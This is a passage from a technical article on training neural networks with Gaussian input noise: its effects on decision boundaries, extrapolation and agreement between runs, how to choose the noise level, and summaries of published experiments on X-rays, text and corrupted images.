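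- If the boundary surrounds the image at a distance of 0.25 within a ten-dimensional subspace, the component of the noise in all ten dimensions counts. Its typical length is 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32, and about 79 per cent of copies cross.

Paiton and colleagues' measurements favour the second case. The team drew random directions within the subspaces spanned by their worst-case directions and found that the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. These subspaces had at most 50 dimensions, so the results don't cover random directions in the full 3,072-dimensional space. The distances also exclude boundary points with impossible pixel values, which removed more than half of the sampled directions in some subspaces of the ordinary network.

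The boundary also curved much more within the worst-case subspaces than within random ones. Gaussian noise spreads its length evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, so most of it goes into directions where the boundary is comparatively flat. Adversarial training, which trains on worst-case changes, concentrates on the sensitive directions. It moved the boundary further away and straightened it, but straightened it less in random subspaces.

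So noise with σ = 0.1 can probably reach the nearest decision boundaries, even though it comes nowhere near another image. If a network misclassifies many noisy copies, its training loss is high, and training pushes those boundaries away from the original image. Once a boundary is flat and more than about 3σ away, fewer than one copy in 700 crosses it, so the noise barely pushes it any further. In a single direction, the noise therefore directly affects the network out to two or three times σ, or 0.2 to 0.3 here.

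It is less clear how much of the disagreement between runs arises this close to the data. Paiton and colleagues trained networks on MNIST from five random seeds and found that the distance from an image to the decision boundary varied less between seeds than between images. Two runs could still disagree near an image if their boundaries were equally far from it but in different directions.

### Between training points

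In the Orange Duck example, noise also controls the curve between the points. In one dimension, a noisy copy can only move towards a neighbouring point or away from all of them, so with enough noise the copies fill the gaps. The calculation above shows that no reasonable σ would fill the gaps between photographs. For a movement of one standard deviation to take an input halfway to the nearest CIFAR-10 image of another class, σ would have to be 1.8, nearly twice the full range of pixel brightness.

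Diffusion models provide a direct test because they are trained with much heavier noise than data augmentation normally uses. As noted earlier, a model that generates new images cannot have learned its noise-averaged target everywhere. In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified where such models fail to learn this target. They prove that, with high probability, the noisy training inputs lie in shells of radius close to σ√d. For ImageNet images in the compressed form these models process, the shells hardly overlapped except in roughly the noisiest fifth of the noise schedule.

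Song and colleagues then compared four sizes of the same model. Larger models came closer to the target inside the shells, where the noisy training inputs lay, but departed further from it outside them. When the researchers added noise to a training image and let the largest model remove it, the model consistently returned the original image, except at the heaviest fifth of noise levels. When the model generated images from scratch, its inputs left the shells after a few steps, and outside them it produced new images.

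The proof that runs with low excess loss must agree therefore applies only to the shells. Song and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so we can't tell from their results whether two models of the same size trained from different seeds would depart from the target in the same way.

Adding noisy copies does not make up for missing data in the gaps between training points. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted y = x² between −3 and 3 with small ReLU networks, whose outputs are straight pieces joined at kinks. As the number of evenly spaced training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use only rose from 10 to 12. The extra points helped the network place its kinks. Noisy copies of the original five points could not supply the same information, because they would mostly fall near those points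 and have the same labels.

However, input noise often improves accuracy on new photographs of familiar kinds, even though these lie between training images, far outside all their shells at small σ. The noise must therefore affect the function beyond the points it reaches directly. This is possible because the same weights compute the function everywhere, so a change that training makes near one image can alter the function near another. Adversarial training, for example, can make the function much more stable around images that the network never trained on. Paiton and colleagues tested a network that had trained with worst-case changes of length 0.5. On new images with worst-case changes of the same length, its accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with zero for the ordinary network.

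The effect of Gaussian noise may carry over to new inputs in the same way, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. It is most plausible for inputs that the network processes much like training images, such as new photographs from the same source or slightly blurred ones. There is less reason to expect it for an image halfway between two training images, such as a blend of a frog and a lorry.

### Far from the data

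Like the cubic curves in the first section, functions that fit the training data equally well can be far apart outside its range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of sin(x) and the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007, so slight measurement error makes them indistinguishable. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Input noise with σ = 0.1 hardly helps distinguish them, because it rarely carries an input more than 0.3 beyond π, where they still differ by only about 0.02. A network's behavior further out must come from its design and training procedure.

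Along any straight line out from the origin, a ReLU network's output has a finite number of kinks, and beyond the last one it is exactly linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that trained networks become nearly linear soon after leaving the data, with straight lines fitting the outputs at an R² above 0.99. They also proved that two-layer networks of infinite width converge to linear functions.

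Other activation functions behave differently. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on y = x² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge, giving about 6x − 9. A network with sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the data were symmetric. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, grew almost linearly on both sides. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000.

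They repeated the GELU experiment at five widths with three seeds each. In fourteen of the fifteen networks, the output kept growing on both sides of the training data. In the other network, every input weight ended up positive, so the output settled at a constant on the left. Even in a very simple problem, then, runs can differ qualitatively this far from the training data.

Because the networks continue in straight lines beyond the training data, small differences between runs also grow in proportion to distance from it. If the data ends at x = 3 and two runs predict the same value there but have slopes of 5.8 and 6.2, their predictions differ by 1.2 at x = 6 and by about 39 at x = 100.

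The drift towards a constant prediction, described in the first section, is a very different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested for it in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and Transformers. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the best constant answer.

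Kang and colleagues traced this to the inner layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to a few directions, and familiar inputs lie mostly along them. Unfamiliar inputs lie less along those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant answer.

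Each result is an average over five training runs, and the spread between runs is modest. But that spread is in the average distance from the constant over a whole test set, so it does not measure whether two runs gave the same prediction for the same image.

There were exceptions. Adversarial inputs moved predictions away from the constant, probably because their design aligns them with the weights. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made it predict higher ages instead. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

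**How both can hold.** The two groups moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues followed a fixed direction outwards, so that the input kept growing. Kang and colleagues used sketches, blurred photographs and other unfamiliar inputs whose values stayed in the normal range. A single ReLU unit can show both patterns. Take

f(x) = max(0, w·x) + b

with 3,072 inputs and a weight vector w of length 1. A familiar input of length 20 that points along w gives 20 + b. An input of the same length in a random direction has a w·x of about 0.36 in size, so the output is close to the constant b. Multiply that second input by 1,000 and, if w·x is positive, the output rises by hundreds and keeps rising in a straight line.

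Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of unlimited growth to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation layers. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the probability of one class can still approach 1 along a ray if its score grows faster than the others. Which class this is may depend on the seed.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one layer normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected prediction bounded for every input. Without one, the network's expected prediction grows without limit for some training sets. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer, separately for each input, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. If an input becomes ten times larger, the values in the layer grow by about the same factor and the rescaling cancels that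 growth.

In experiments on three simple curves, with five seeds each, ordinary ReLU networks continued in straight lines and networks with layer normalisation levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50 per cent of the variance in the target, compared with 31 per cent for the ordinary network, although all did about equally well on small proteins. The theorem concerns the average over starting weights and doesn't limit how far individual runs may lie from it.

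Ziomek and colleagues also offer an explanation for the drift to a constant. Their proof of unlimited growth assumes that the training inputs all point in broadly similar directions, which rarely holds in very high dimensions because most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular. This explanation seems right for inputs centred on zero, but raw pixel values are never negative, so uncentred photographs do point in broadly similar directions.

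In the Orange Duck example, noise also kept the curve near the last label beyond the outermost point, where the curve without noise had been steep. This follows from straight-line continuation, because if the noise makes the curve flat where the data end, it stays flat beyond them.

The effect is smaller but still present when the training data are densely spaced. Suppose training inputs fill the range from −3 to 3, with labels x². A noisy input at x = 3 must have come from a training input at or below 3, so its average label is below 9. For σ = 0.1, the slope of the noise-averaged target peaks at about 5.3 near x = 2.7, then falls to 2.1 at x = 3 and 0.7 at x = 3.2. A ReLU network that continued from x = 3 with a slope of 2.1 would predict about 15 at x = 6, compared with 27 without noise. The correct value is 36, so the noise would make the prediction less extreme but also less accurate.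 A real network would probably flatten less, because only about one noisy input in 150 lands beyond x = 3.

Smaller slopes should also bring the outputs of different runs closer together. If noise reduced every run's slope by the same factor, the differences between outputs would shrink by that factor at every distance from the training data. The differences would still grow with distance unless the slopes became identical.

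In high dimensions, training with noise might strengthen the drift to a constant. The slope penalty acts in every direction, including those in which training images hardly vary, where weights may otherwise keep part of their random starting values. If those weights shrink, the output for inputs that depart in such directions would depend mostly on the biases, which depend largely on how common each label is. But for images corrupted by Gaussian noise, the drift should weaken, because training with noise makes the network more likely to give them the same label as the clean images. Kang and colleagues and Ziomek and colleagues trained without added noise, so their experiments don't support either prediction.

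## Choosing the noise level and training with it

Gaussian data augmentation takes a few lines of code, but its effect depends on the noise level σ, the scale of the inputs and the length of training. No formula gives the best σ for a new problem, so the reliable way to choose it is to train networks at several values of σ and compare them.

### The procedure

1. Put the inputs on a common scale and state σ in those units.
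2. Measure how far training inputs are from their nearest neighbours with a different label. This gives an upper limit for σ.
3. Train several runs at σ = 0 and at a series of increasing values.
4. Draw fresh noise at every training step.
5. Decide what share of the inputs stays clean.
6. Train until the agreement between runs levels off, and not just the loss.
7. Switch the noise off before testing.
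8. Choose σ by accuracy and agreement together, on shifted validation data, and keep other shifted data for the final test.

The noise level σ is relative to the scale of the inputs, which are usually standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so σ = 0.1 on the original scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.4 after standardising. For images, it is safer to use one mean and one standard deviation for all pixels, because some corner pixels are almost always black and dividing by their own tiny standard deviations would make their rare non-black values huge.

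Noise should seldom move an input halfway to a differently labelled one, so the distances in step 2 limit σ. If the two inputs are a distance D apart, keeping σ below D/6 means that fewer than one noisy copy in 700 moves halfway. The closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10 is 3.61 apart, which limits σ to 0.6. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found a few duplicate and very noisy images in a subset of ImageNet. Such images can bring the smallest distance close to zero, so a low percentile is a better guide than the minimum.

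The limit is a poor guide to the best noise level. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, using uniform noise and measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. On two-dimensional data where the closest pair was 0.008 apart, a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) was most accurate on clean inputs when trained with noise of up to 0.007. On CIFAR-10 the closest pair was 0.212 apart, but a neural network was most accurate with noise of up to 0.01. Noise at that level raised accuracy from 91.7 to 91.9 per cent over 20 runs, a gain that was not statistically significant.

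The sweep should cover a wide range, with each value two or three times the last. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got the best results on corrupted ImageNet photographs with σ ≈ 0.5, on pixels from 0 to 1. That is nearly ninety times the standard deviation of the noise that worked best for Siedel and colleagues on clean CIFAR-10 images. The two studies used different images and networks, but they also had different goals. When Siedel and colleagues tested on very noisy images, their best level rose about tenfold.

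Rusak and colleagues also clipped noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5, clipping makes a black pixel about 0.2 brighter on average, so the noise no longer has zero mean and the formulas for Gaussian noise are only approximate.

They added noise to only half the images in each batch, the group of examples used in one training step, to preserve accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. But if half the inputs are clean, the slope penalty is half as strong, and σ has to rise by a factor of √2 to restore it. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) tests nine shares of noisy images, from 0 to 100 per cent.

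Training has to last long enough for the noise to take effect. In a linear model, the half-life of the leftover starting weights is long when σ is small, and it doubles if half the inputs are clean. Deep networks have no such formula, so it is best to save checkpoints throughout each run and measure churn at each one. If churn is still falling after the loss has levelled off, training should continue.

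The choice of validation data can determine whether noise seems to help at all. In Siedel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on clean images varied almost three times as much between runs when networks were trained with the highest level of noise as when they were trained without noise, but accuracy on test images with that same amount of noise varied only a quarter as much. If a network will be used on unfamiliar inputs, the validation set should contain such inputs, but not the ones in the final test. Rusak and colleagues appear to have chosen σ on the benchmark where they reported their gains, which probably makes the gains look slightly too large. ImageNet-C has a separate set of corruptions, including speckle noise, that can be used for validation.

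### How mistakes show

**Oversmoothing.** Too much noise flattens real features of the data. With densely spaced training inputs, the noise-averaged target shrinks a wave of period P by the factor

exp(−2π²σ²/P²).

At σ = P/10 the wave loses 18 per cent of its height, and at σ = P/4 it loses 71 per cent. The error on clean training inputs therefore rises, mostly where the correct output changes steeply. If the noise is extremely large, the network ignores its input. *Uncertainty quantification in the machine-learning inference from neutron star probability distribution* (2024) describes networks that infer the properties of neutron-star matter from observed masses and radii, and that gave a nearly constant answer when trained with large noise. Churn will be low when the answer is nearly constant, so it is worth checking that the predictions still vary from one input to another.

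**Noise that changes the true label.** Suppose the label is "fever" for temperatures above 38 °C. With σ = 0.3 °C, 16 per cent of the noisy copies of a reading of 38.3 °C fall below the threshold but keep the label "fever". The network's predictions become less confident near the threshold, which looks much like oversmoothing. To tell the two apart, someone can relabel a sample of noisy inputs without seeing the original labels and count how many labels differ.

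**Noise drawn only once.** A program can reuse the same noise by accident, for instance if it stores the noisy images or resets its random number generator on every pass through the data. The loss then keeps falling on the reused copies but stays high on fresh ones. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that seems to show this problem. Five workers trained copies of a network on noisy MNIST digits and periodically averaged their weights. With heavy noise, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps between averages rose from 1 to 40, apparently because the workers reused the same noisy images and fitted the noise. The number of steps hardly mattered when there was little noise.

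**Mismatched normalisation statistics.** Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each value using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. For testing, they use averages stored during training, which noise distorts. For example, if a unit subtracts one pixel from its neighbour and the result has a standard deviation of 0.05 on clean images, noise with σ = 0.1 raises this to 0.15. The unit's rescaled output on clean test images is then only a third as large as it was during training. A sign of this problem is that accuracy on clean images changes markedly when the layers use the batch's own statistics instead of the stored ones. One possible remedy is recomputing the stored averages on clean training images. This doesn't always help, because the later layers learned from noisy values, so it needs checking on validation data.

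**Several valid answers.** A driver can pass an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right. If the training data contain both answers for similar situations, noise makes their inputs overlap, and a network trained on squared error predicts the average, which is straight ahead. All runs may agree on this average. Predictions that fall between clusters of labels are a sign of the problem. *Noise, Neural Networks, and Flow-Matching* demonstrates the averaging on a toy problem and suggests flow matching, a method that learns to sample from the possible answers. With flow matching, more input noise makes the outputs jump between answers instead of blurring them. Two runs can then differ simply because they sampled different valid answers.

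### Other ways to smooth a network

Penalizing the network's slope directly avoids the need for random noise. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) preferred penalties to noise, partly because they required less computation. Training methods that process the whole dataset at every step need many noisy copies of each example, whereas a penalty adds little computation. He also pointed out that Bayesian methods can set a penalty's strength without separate validation data. The argument about computation no longer holds for most networks, because they train on small batches. Adding fresh noise to each batch takes almost no computation, while a slope penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

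Noise can also be added to hidden layers, but the effect of a given σ there depends on the scale of the activations, which training can change. If training multiplies the weights and biases before the noise by ten and divides the weights after it by ten, a ReLU network computes the same function and the noise has a tenth of its former effect. Weight decay and normalisation layers limit this rescaling. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) added noise to both inputs and hidden layers, blended pairs of images, and penalised predictions that changed when the image was altered. Accuracy on corrupted photographs and on artistic renditions of objects rose by over 4 per cent compared with an earlier augmentation method, but this is the combined effect of all these techniques.

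Another option is to fit the noise to the shape of the data. Training inputs often lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and ordinary Gaussian noise mostly pushes them off that surface. *Staying on the Manifold* tested noise that moves inputs along the surface instead. On a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet where points on neighbouring layers are close in space but may have very different labels, this noise cut the error to 47% of its former value, averaged over five runs, while ordinary noise left it unchanged. On a sphere and several other simple surfaces, the choice of noise made little difference.

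Shaped noise is less useful for reducing seed-dependence, because it never moves inputs off the surface and so doesn't cause training to change the weights in directions that lead off it. In the earlier two-cue example, all training inputs lie on one line. Noise along that line would leave predictions for the test input (1, −1) varying by 1.09 between runs, the same as without noise.

### Multiplicative noise

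Multiplicative noise replaces each coordinate xⱼ with cⱼxⱼ, where cⱼ is a Gaussian number with mean 1 and standard deviation κ. In a linear model, this adds the penalty

κ² Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²,

which does not depend on the units of measurement. If a coordinate becomes ten times larger, its weight can become ten times smaller, and the penalty stays the same. In the two-cue example, both cues therefore contribute equally to the output on the training inputs. With κ = 0.1, every run predicts −4.5 for the test input, whereas additive noise with σ = 0.1 led every run to predict 0.88. Both kinds of noise make the runs agree, but on opposite classes. Multiplicative noise also leaves zeros unchanged. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it keep their random starting values, and they affect the output as soon as a test image has something there.

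Kolomyaki and colleagues proved a convergence result for this kind of noise in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where training changes only the first-layer weights. Averaging over the noise rounds off the kink in each ReLU unit. If z is the unit's clean input and s is the standard deviation that the noise gives it, the average output is

zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. The expected loss is then approximately the squared error of the rounded network plus a penalty on its weights. After k training steps, the expected loss on clean training inputs is at most

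(1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ L₀ + a floor that rises with κ,

where L₀ is the initial loss, η the learning rate, and λ₀ a positive number that depends on the training inputs. In a simulation with 500 examples and 100 hidden units, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, at higher values for larger κ.

The result requires small κ, fresh noise at every step, and a number of hidden units that grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples. Kyrillidis (2026), one of the researchers, acknowledges the limits to two layers and small κ in the summary *How a little Gaussian dust changes how a network learns*. The theorem does not address whether runs with different seeds agree. It guarantees that each unit's weights stay close to their random starting values, so the training loss can converge while the seed still influences the trained network.

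### Noise on text

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), and nobody can add 0.1 to a word. But a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can carry noise. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, did this while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, they drew every noise value uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

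α/√(Ld).

This gives the noise on the whole text a magnitude of about α/√3, however long the text is, so each token in a longer text receives less noise. In a check of whether the noise changed any words, the token nearest to each noisy embedding was always the original up to α = 15, but some tokens changed from α = 25.

The main test, AlpacaEval, uses another model to judge how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 won 29.8 per cent of comparisons without noise and 64.7 per cent with it. The average gain over four datasets was 15 percentage points, and scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Noise raised the loss on the training data but slightly lowered it on a different instruction dataset. Gaussian noise worked about as well as uniform noise.

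Some of the gain came from the length of the answers, which nearly tripled on Alpaca. Asking an ordinary model for long, comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32 to 48 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a model trained with noise. Jain and colleagues chose the best of three noise levels on AlpacaEval itself. They used the same seed for every run, so the experiments do not show whether noise made runs more alike.

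Later results were mixed. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) tried several noise levels on clinical language models and found that α = 5 worked best. The *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) found that human judges preferred the model trained with noise in 55 per cent of comparisons, but in only 48 per cent when both models had trained on the full set of 4 million examples. This drop fits the view that noise mainly prevents overfitting to small datasets.

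### Averaging over noise at test time

Randomised smoothing, a different technique, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of one test input, passes them through a trained network, and takes a majority vote or an average of the outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in 2019 to guarantee that changing an input by less than a certain amount cannot alter the vote. Such guarantees are possible because averaging limits the slope. If a network's output lies between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise has a slope of at most about 0.4/σ, however steep the network itself is.

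Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an input makes each run more stable, but it does not necessarily make different runs agree. In a linear model, positive and negative noise cancel, so averaging leaves every prediction unchanged, and the two-cue runs would still vary by 1.09. Averaging brings runs closer only where they differ in details much finer than σ. It also takes more compute per prediction, and with 100 noisy copies the share of votes for a class still has a random error of up to 5 percentage points.

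### A worked sweep

The figures below are invented. A team trains a network to sort photographs of fruit into ten classes, with ten runs at each noise level. The shifted validation photographs come from a second camera, and the team keeps photographs from a third camera for the final test. Churn can be at most twice the error rate.

| σ | Accuracy, familiar camera | Accuracy, second camera | Churn, second camera | Churn as a share of its ceiling |
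|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 94.3% | 72.0% | 27.4% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 93.5% | 76.0% | 20.2% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 17.2% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 62.0% | 14.4% | 19% |

Accuracy on the familiar camera is highest at σ = 0.05, accuracy on the second camera at 0.2, and agreement at 0.8. Raising σ from 0 to 0.05 lowers churn by 2.6 points, but nearly all of that drop could come from the higher accuracy, since churn as a share of its ceiling barely changes.

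At σ = 0.8, two runs agree on 85.6 per cent of the second camera's photographs, but each is right on only 62 per cent, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23.6 per cent. This minimum is 8.8 per cent at σ = 0.4 and 3.8 per cent at σ = 0.2.

The choice is between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4. The team chooses 0.2 because it had decided before the sweep to give up at most one percentage point of accuracy on the second camera for better agreement. With a limit of two points, it would have chosen 0.4. The team then trains networks with new seeds at σ = 0 and σ = 0.2 and compares them on the third camera.

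## What experiments on shifted data found

Researchers who test noise-trained networks on unfamiliar data usually report average accuracy over a few runs, which gives little information about whether the runs agree. An exception is a 2025 study of chest X-rays that used 31 training runs with noise and 31 without. In its main experiment, noise made the networks more accurate on images from other hospitals but also made their scores vary more from seed to seed.

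### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *Noise Injection: Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Limited Size Datasets*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. The training set had only 509 images, 245 of COVID-19 and 264 of other pneumonia, from two collections in one Spanish medical network. They tested the networks on a familiar set of 97 more images from the same two collections and an unfamiliar set of 849 images from four other collections, three American and one German.

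They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its feature layers and trained only the classification head, which has about 174,000 weights. In the noise group, each image received random noise on each pass through the data. The four types were Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), multiplicative speckle noise, Poisson noise (which imitates the random arrival of X-ray photons) and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white).

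The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher pneumonia score than a randomly chosen COVID-19 image. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over 31 seeds on the unfamiliar images. The last column is the variance with noise divided by the variance without it.

| Measure | Without noise | With noise | Variance ratio |
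|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.827 ± 0.018 | 0.879 ± 0.033 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy | 0.714 ± 0.036 | 0.792 ± 0.050 | 1.9 |
| F1 score | 0.773 ± 0.038 | 0.842 ± 0.049 | 1.7 |
| Recall (share of pneumonia recognised) | 0.673 ± 0.061 | 0.775 ± 0.082 | 1.8 |
| Specificity (share of COVID-19 recognised) | 0.825 ± 0.046 | 0.837 ± 0.095 | 4.3 |

Every average improved, but every standard deviation also grew. In the variance-ratio test, the critical value for two groups of 31 is 1.84 if the test is one-sided and 2.07 if it is two-sided. The ratios for AUROC and specificity exceed both values, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger spread in those two measures. The ratios for the other three are borderline or below.

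The standard deviation of AUROC grew even more on familiar images, from 0.010 to 0.042. Since the extra variation was not limited to the new hospitals, noise seems to have made training as a whole less repeatable.

These figures describe how much overall accuracy varied between runs. Mai and Hall did not report churn, but the means and standard deviations give rough limits for it. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across seeds, two noise-trained runs differ in accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points on average, so their average churn must be at least that large. It can be at most twice the error rate, or 41.6 per cent. Without noise, the limits are 4.1 and 57.2 per cent. The experiment is evidence that noise can widen the differences in accuracy between runs, but these limits are too wide to show whether it raised or lowered churn.

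### The gap between familiar and unfamiliar images

Mai and Hall focused mainly on the gap between a network's score on familiar images and its score on unfamiliar ones, since a hospital would like the first to predict the second. Noise cut the AUROC gap from 0.060 to 0.021 and the accuracy gap from 0.059 to 0.020, but it widened the specificity gap from 0.046 to 0.112.

The specificity gap widened because specificity fell on familiar images, from 0.778 to 0.725, and rose slightly on images from new hospitals, from 0.825 to 0.837. Part of the improvement in the AUROC gap came from a drop in AUROC on familiar images, from 0.886 to 0.858. A method can narrow such a gap by making a network worse on familiar data, so the scores are a better guide than the gaps.

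In three further experiments, the two classes of training images came from unrelated medical networks. The neural network could therefore learn a shortcut, because any feature that identified the hospital also identified the disease. The test images came from the remaining collections.

| COVID-19 source, pneumonia source | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
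|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, United States | 0.747 ± 0.052 | 0.774 ± 0.039 | 0.726 ± 0.009 | 0.723 ± 0.010 |
| Germany, Spain | 0.721 ± 0.028 | 0.768 ± 0.022 | 0.694 ± 0.007 | 0.688 ± 0.006 |
| Spain, United States | 0.661 ± 0.059 | 0.713 ± 0.080 | 0.685 ± 0.056 | 0.710 ± 0.083 |

Mai and Hall conclude that noise helps less as the training sources become more dissimilar. The evidence is mixed. The gain in accuracy vanished in two of the three experiments, but AUROC still rose by 0.027 to 0.052, compared with 0.052 in the main experiment. Overall performance clearly got worse. With German and Spanish sources, networks trained without noise had an AUROC of 0.999 on familiar images and 0.721 on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if they had mostly learned to recognise the source. Noise reduced the AUROC on familiar images only to 0.971.

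The spread of AUROC fell in two of these experiments and rose in the third. The variance ratios are all between 1.6 and 1.84, too small to be significant in a two-sided test. Together, the four experiments don't support a general rule that noise increases the spread between runs, let alone a rule that noise reduces it.

On the German and American sources, the runs were consistent but wrong. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was only about 0.01, because nearly every run classified nearly every image as pneumonia. With or without noise, the networks recognised only 12 per cent of the COVID-19 images.

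### What the X-ray study cannot settle

Because the experiment used a mixture of four kinds of noise, its results can't isolate the effect of the Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise changes a few pixels greatly, so the small-noise theory doesn't apply to it, and speckle noise leaves black regions unchanged. Any of the four might have raised the accuracy, and a different one might have increased the spread.

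The frozen layers are a more serious limitation. They compute the same features in every run, so the seed affects only the small trainable part, the order of the images and the noise draws. The noise cannot smooth the frozen layers, only change how the trainable part uses their output. A network trained from scratch can differ between seeds in far more ways, and noise could smooth more of it, so its spread across seeds might respond quite differently.

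Early stopping may explain some of the extra variation. Training stopped when AUROC on 56 validation images had not improved for five passes through the data. Noise probably makes that score fluctuate more, which would make some runs stop much earlier than others. Stopping early also gives the noise little time to remove the influence of the starting weights. Repeating the experiment with only Gaussian noise and a fixed number of passes, and recording each run's predictions, would test these explanations. This would take little compute because the trainable part is small.

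### Gaussian noise compared with other kinds

Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, compared many ways of adding randomness to training, including noise on inputs, labels, weights, gradients and hidden layers. They tuned each method over 50 trials on a single seed, then trained three runs with the best settings. For images, the unfamiliar inputs were copies of the test set altered by 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

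The table gives the average error rate on corrupted images and its standard deviation over three runs. TinyImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. AugMix, the best single method on these tests, blends several altered versions of each training image.

| Dataset | No noise | Gaussian input noise | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 20.18 ± 0.09% | 20.23 ± 0.22% | 15.67 ± 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.32 ± 0.24% | 31.97 ± 0.31% | 18.75 ± 0.25% |
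| CIFAR-100 | 61.52 ± 0.52% | 61.14 ± 1.60% | 46.05 ± 0.13% |
| TinyImageNet | 75.65 ± 0.19% | 75.12 ± 0.06% | 61.58 ± 0.16% |

Gaussian input noise hardly changed the error rate. The same was true on black-and-white sketches of the TinyImageNet classes, a much larger shift, where the error rate went from 89.6 to 89.3 per cent. With AugMix, it was 83.1 per cent.

With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation was larger on three datasets and smaller on one. Three runs are far too few to interpret these differences, because the variance ratio would have to exceed 19 to be significant even in a one-sided test, and the largest in the table is about 10.

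The weak results may be due more to the choice of σ than to Gaussian noise itself. Ferianc and colleagues searched values up to 0.1 and picked the one that gave the best predictions on familiar validation images. Siedel and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing σ this way favours very weak noise. The comparison is fair for someone who has no shifted data to tune on, but it doesn't show how well Gaussian noise could do with a better σ.

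Gaussian input noise did better on tables of numbers. In regression tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete, it was among the three best methods on shifted data, along with two that randomly switch off parts of the network. But most of those shifts added random noise to the inputs or multiplied the inputs by it, so the networks had trained on data very similar to the test data. On five tabular classification tasks, Gaussian noise changed the error rate on shifted data by at most 0.2 percentage points.

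### Gains and losses on corrupted photographs

Earlier work had already found that stronger Gaussian noise does have a large effect on accuracy on corrupted images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, adding fresh noise to each image with σ drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit. They measured accuracy on 15 corruptions, leaving out Gaussian noise. Average accuracy rose from 76.3 to 81.2 per cent with a limit of 0.1, but fell to 74.7 per cent with a limit of 0.4.

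The average hides very different results for individual corruptions:

| Corruption | No noise | σ up to 0.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | +32.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | +28.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 89.0% | +15.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | +12.8 |
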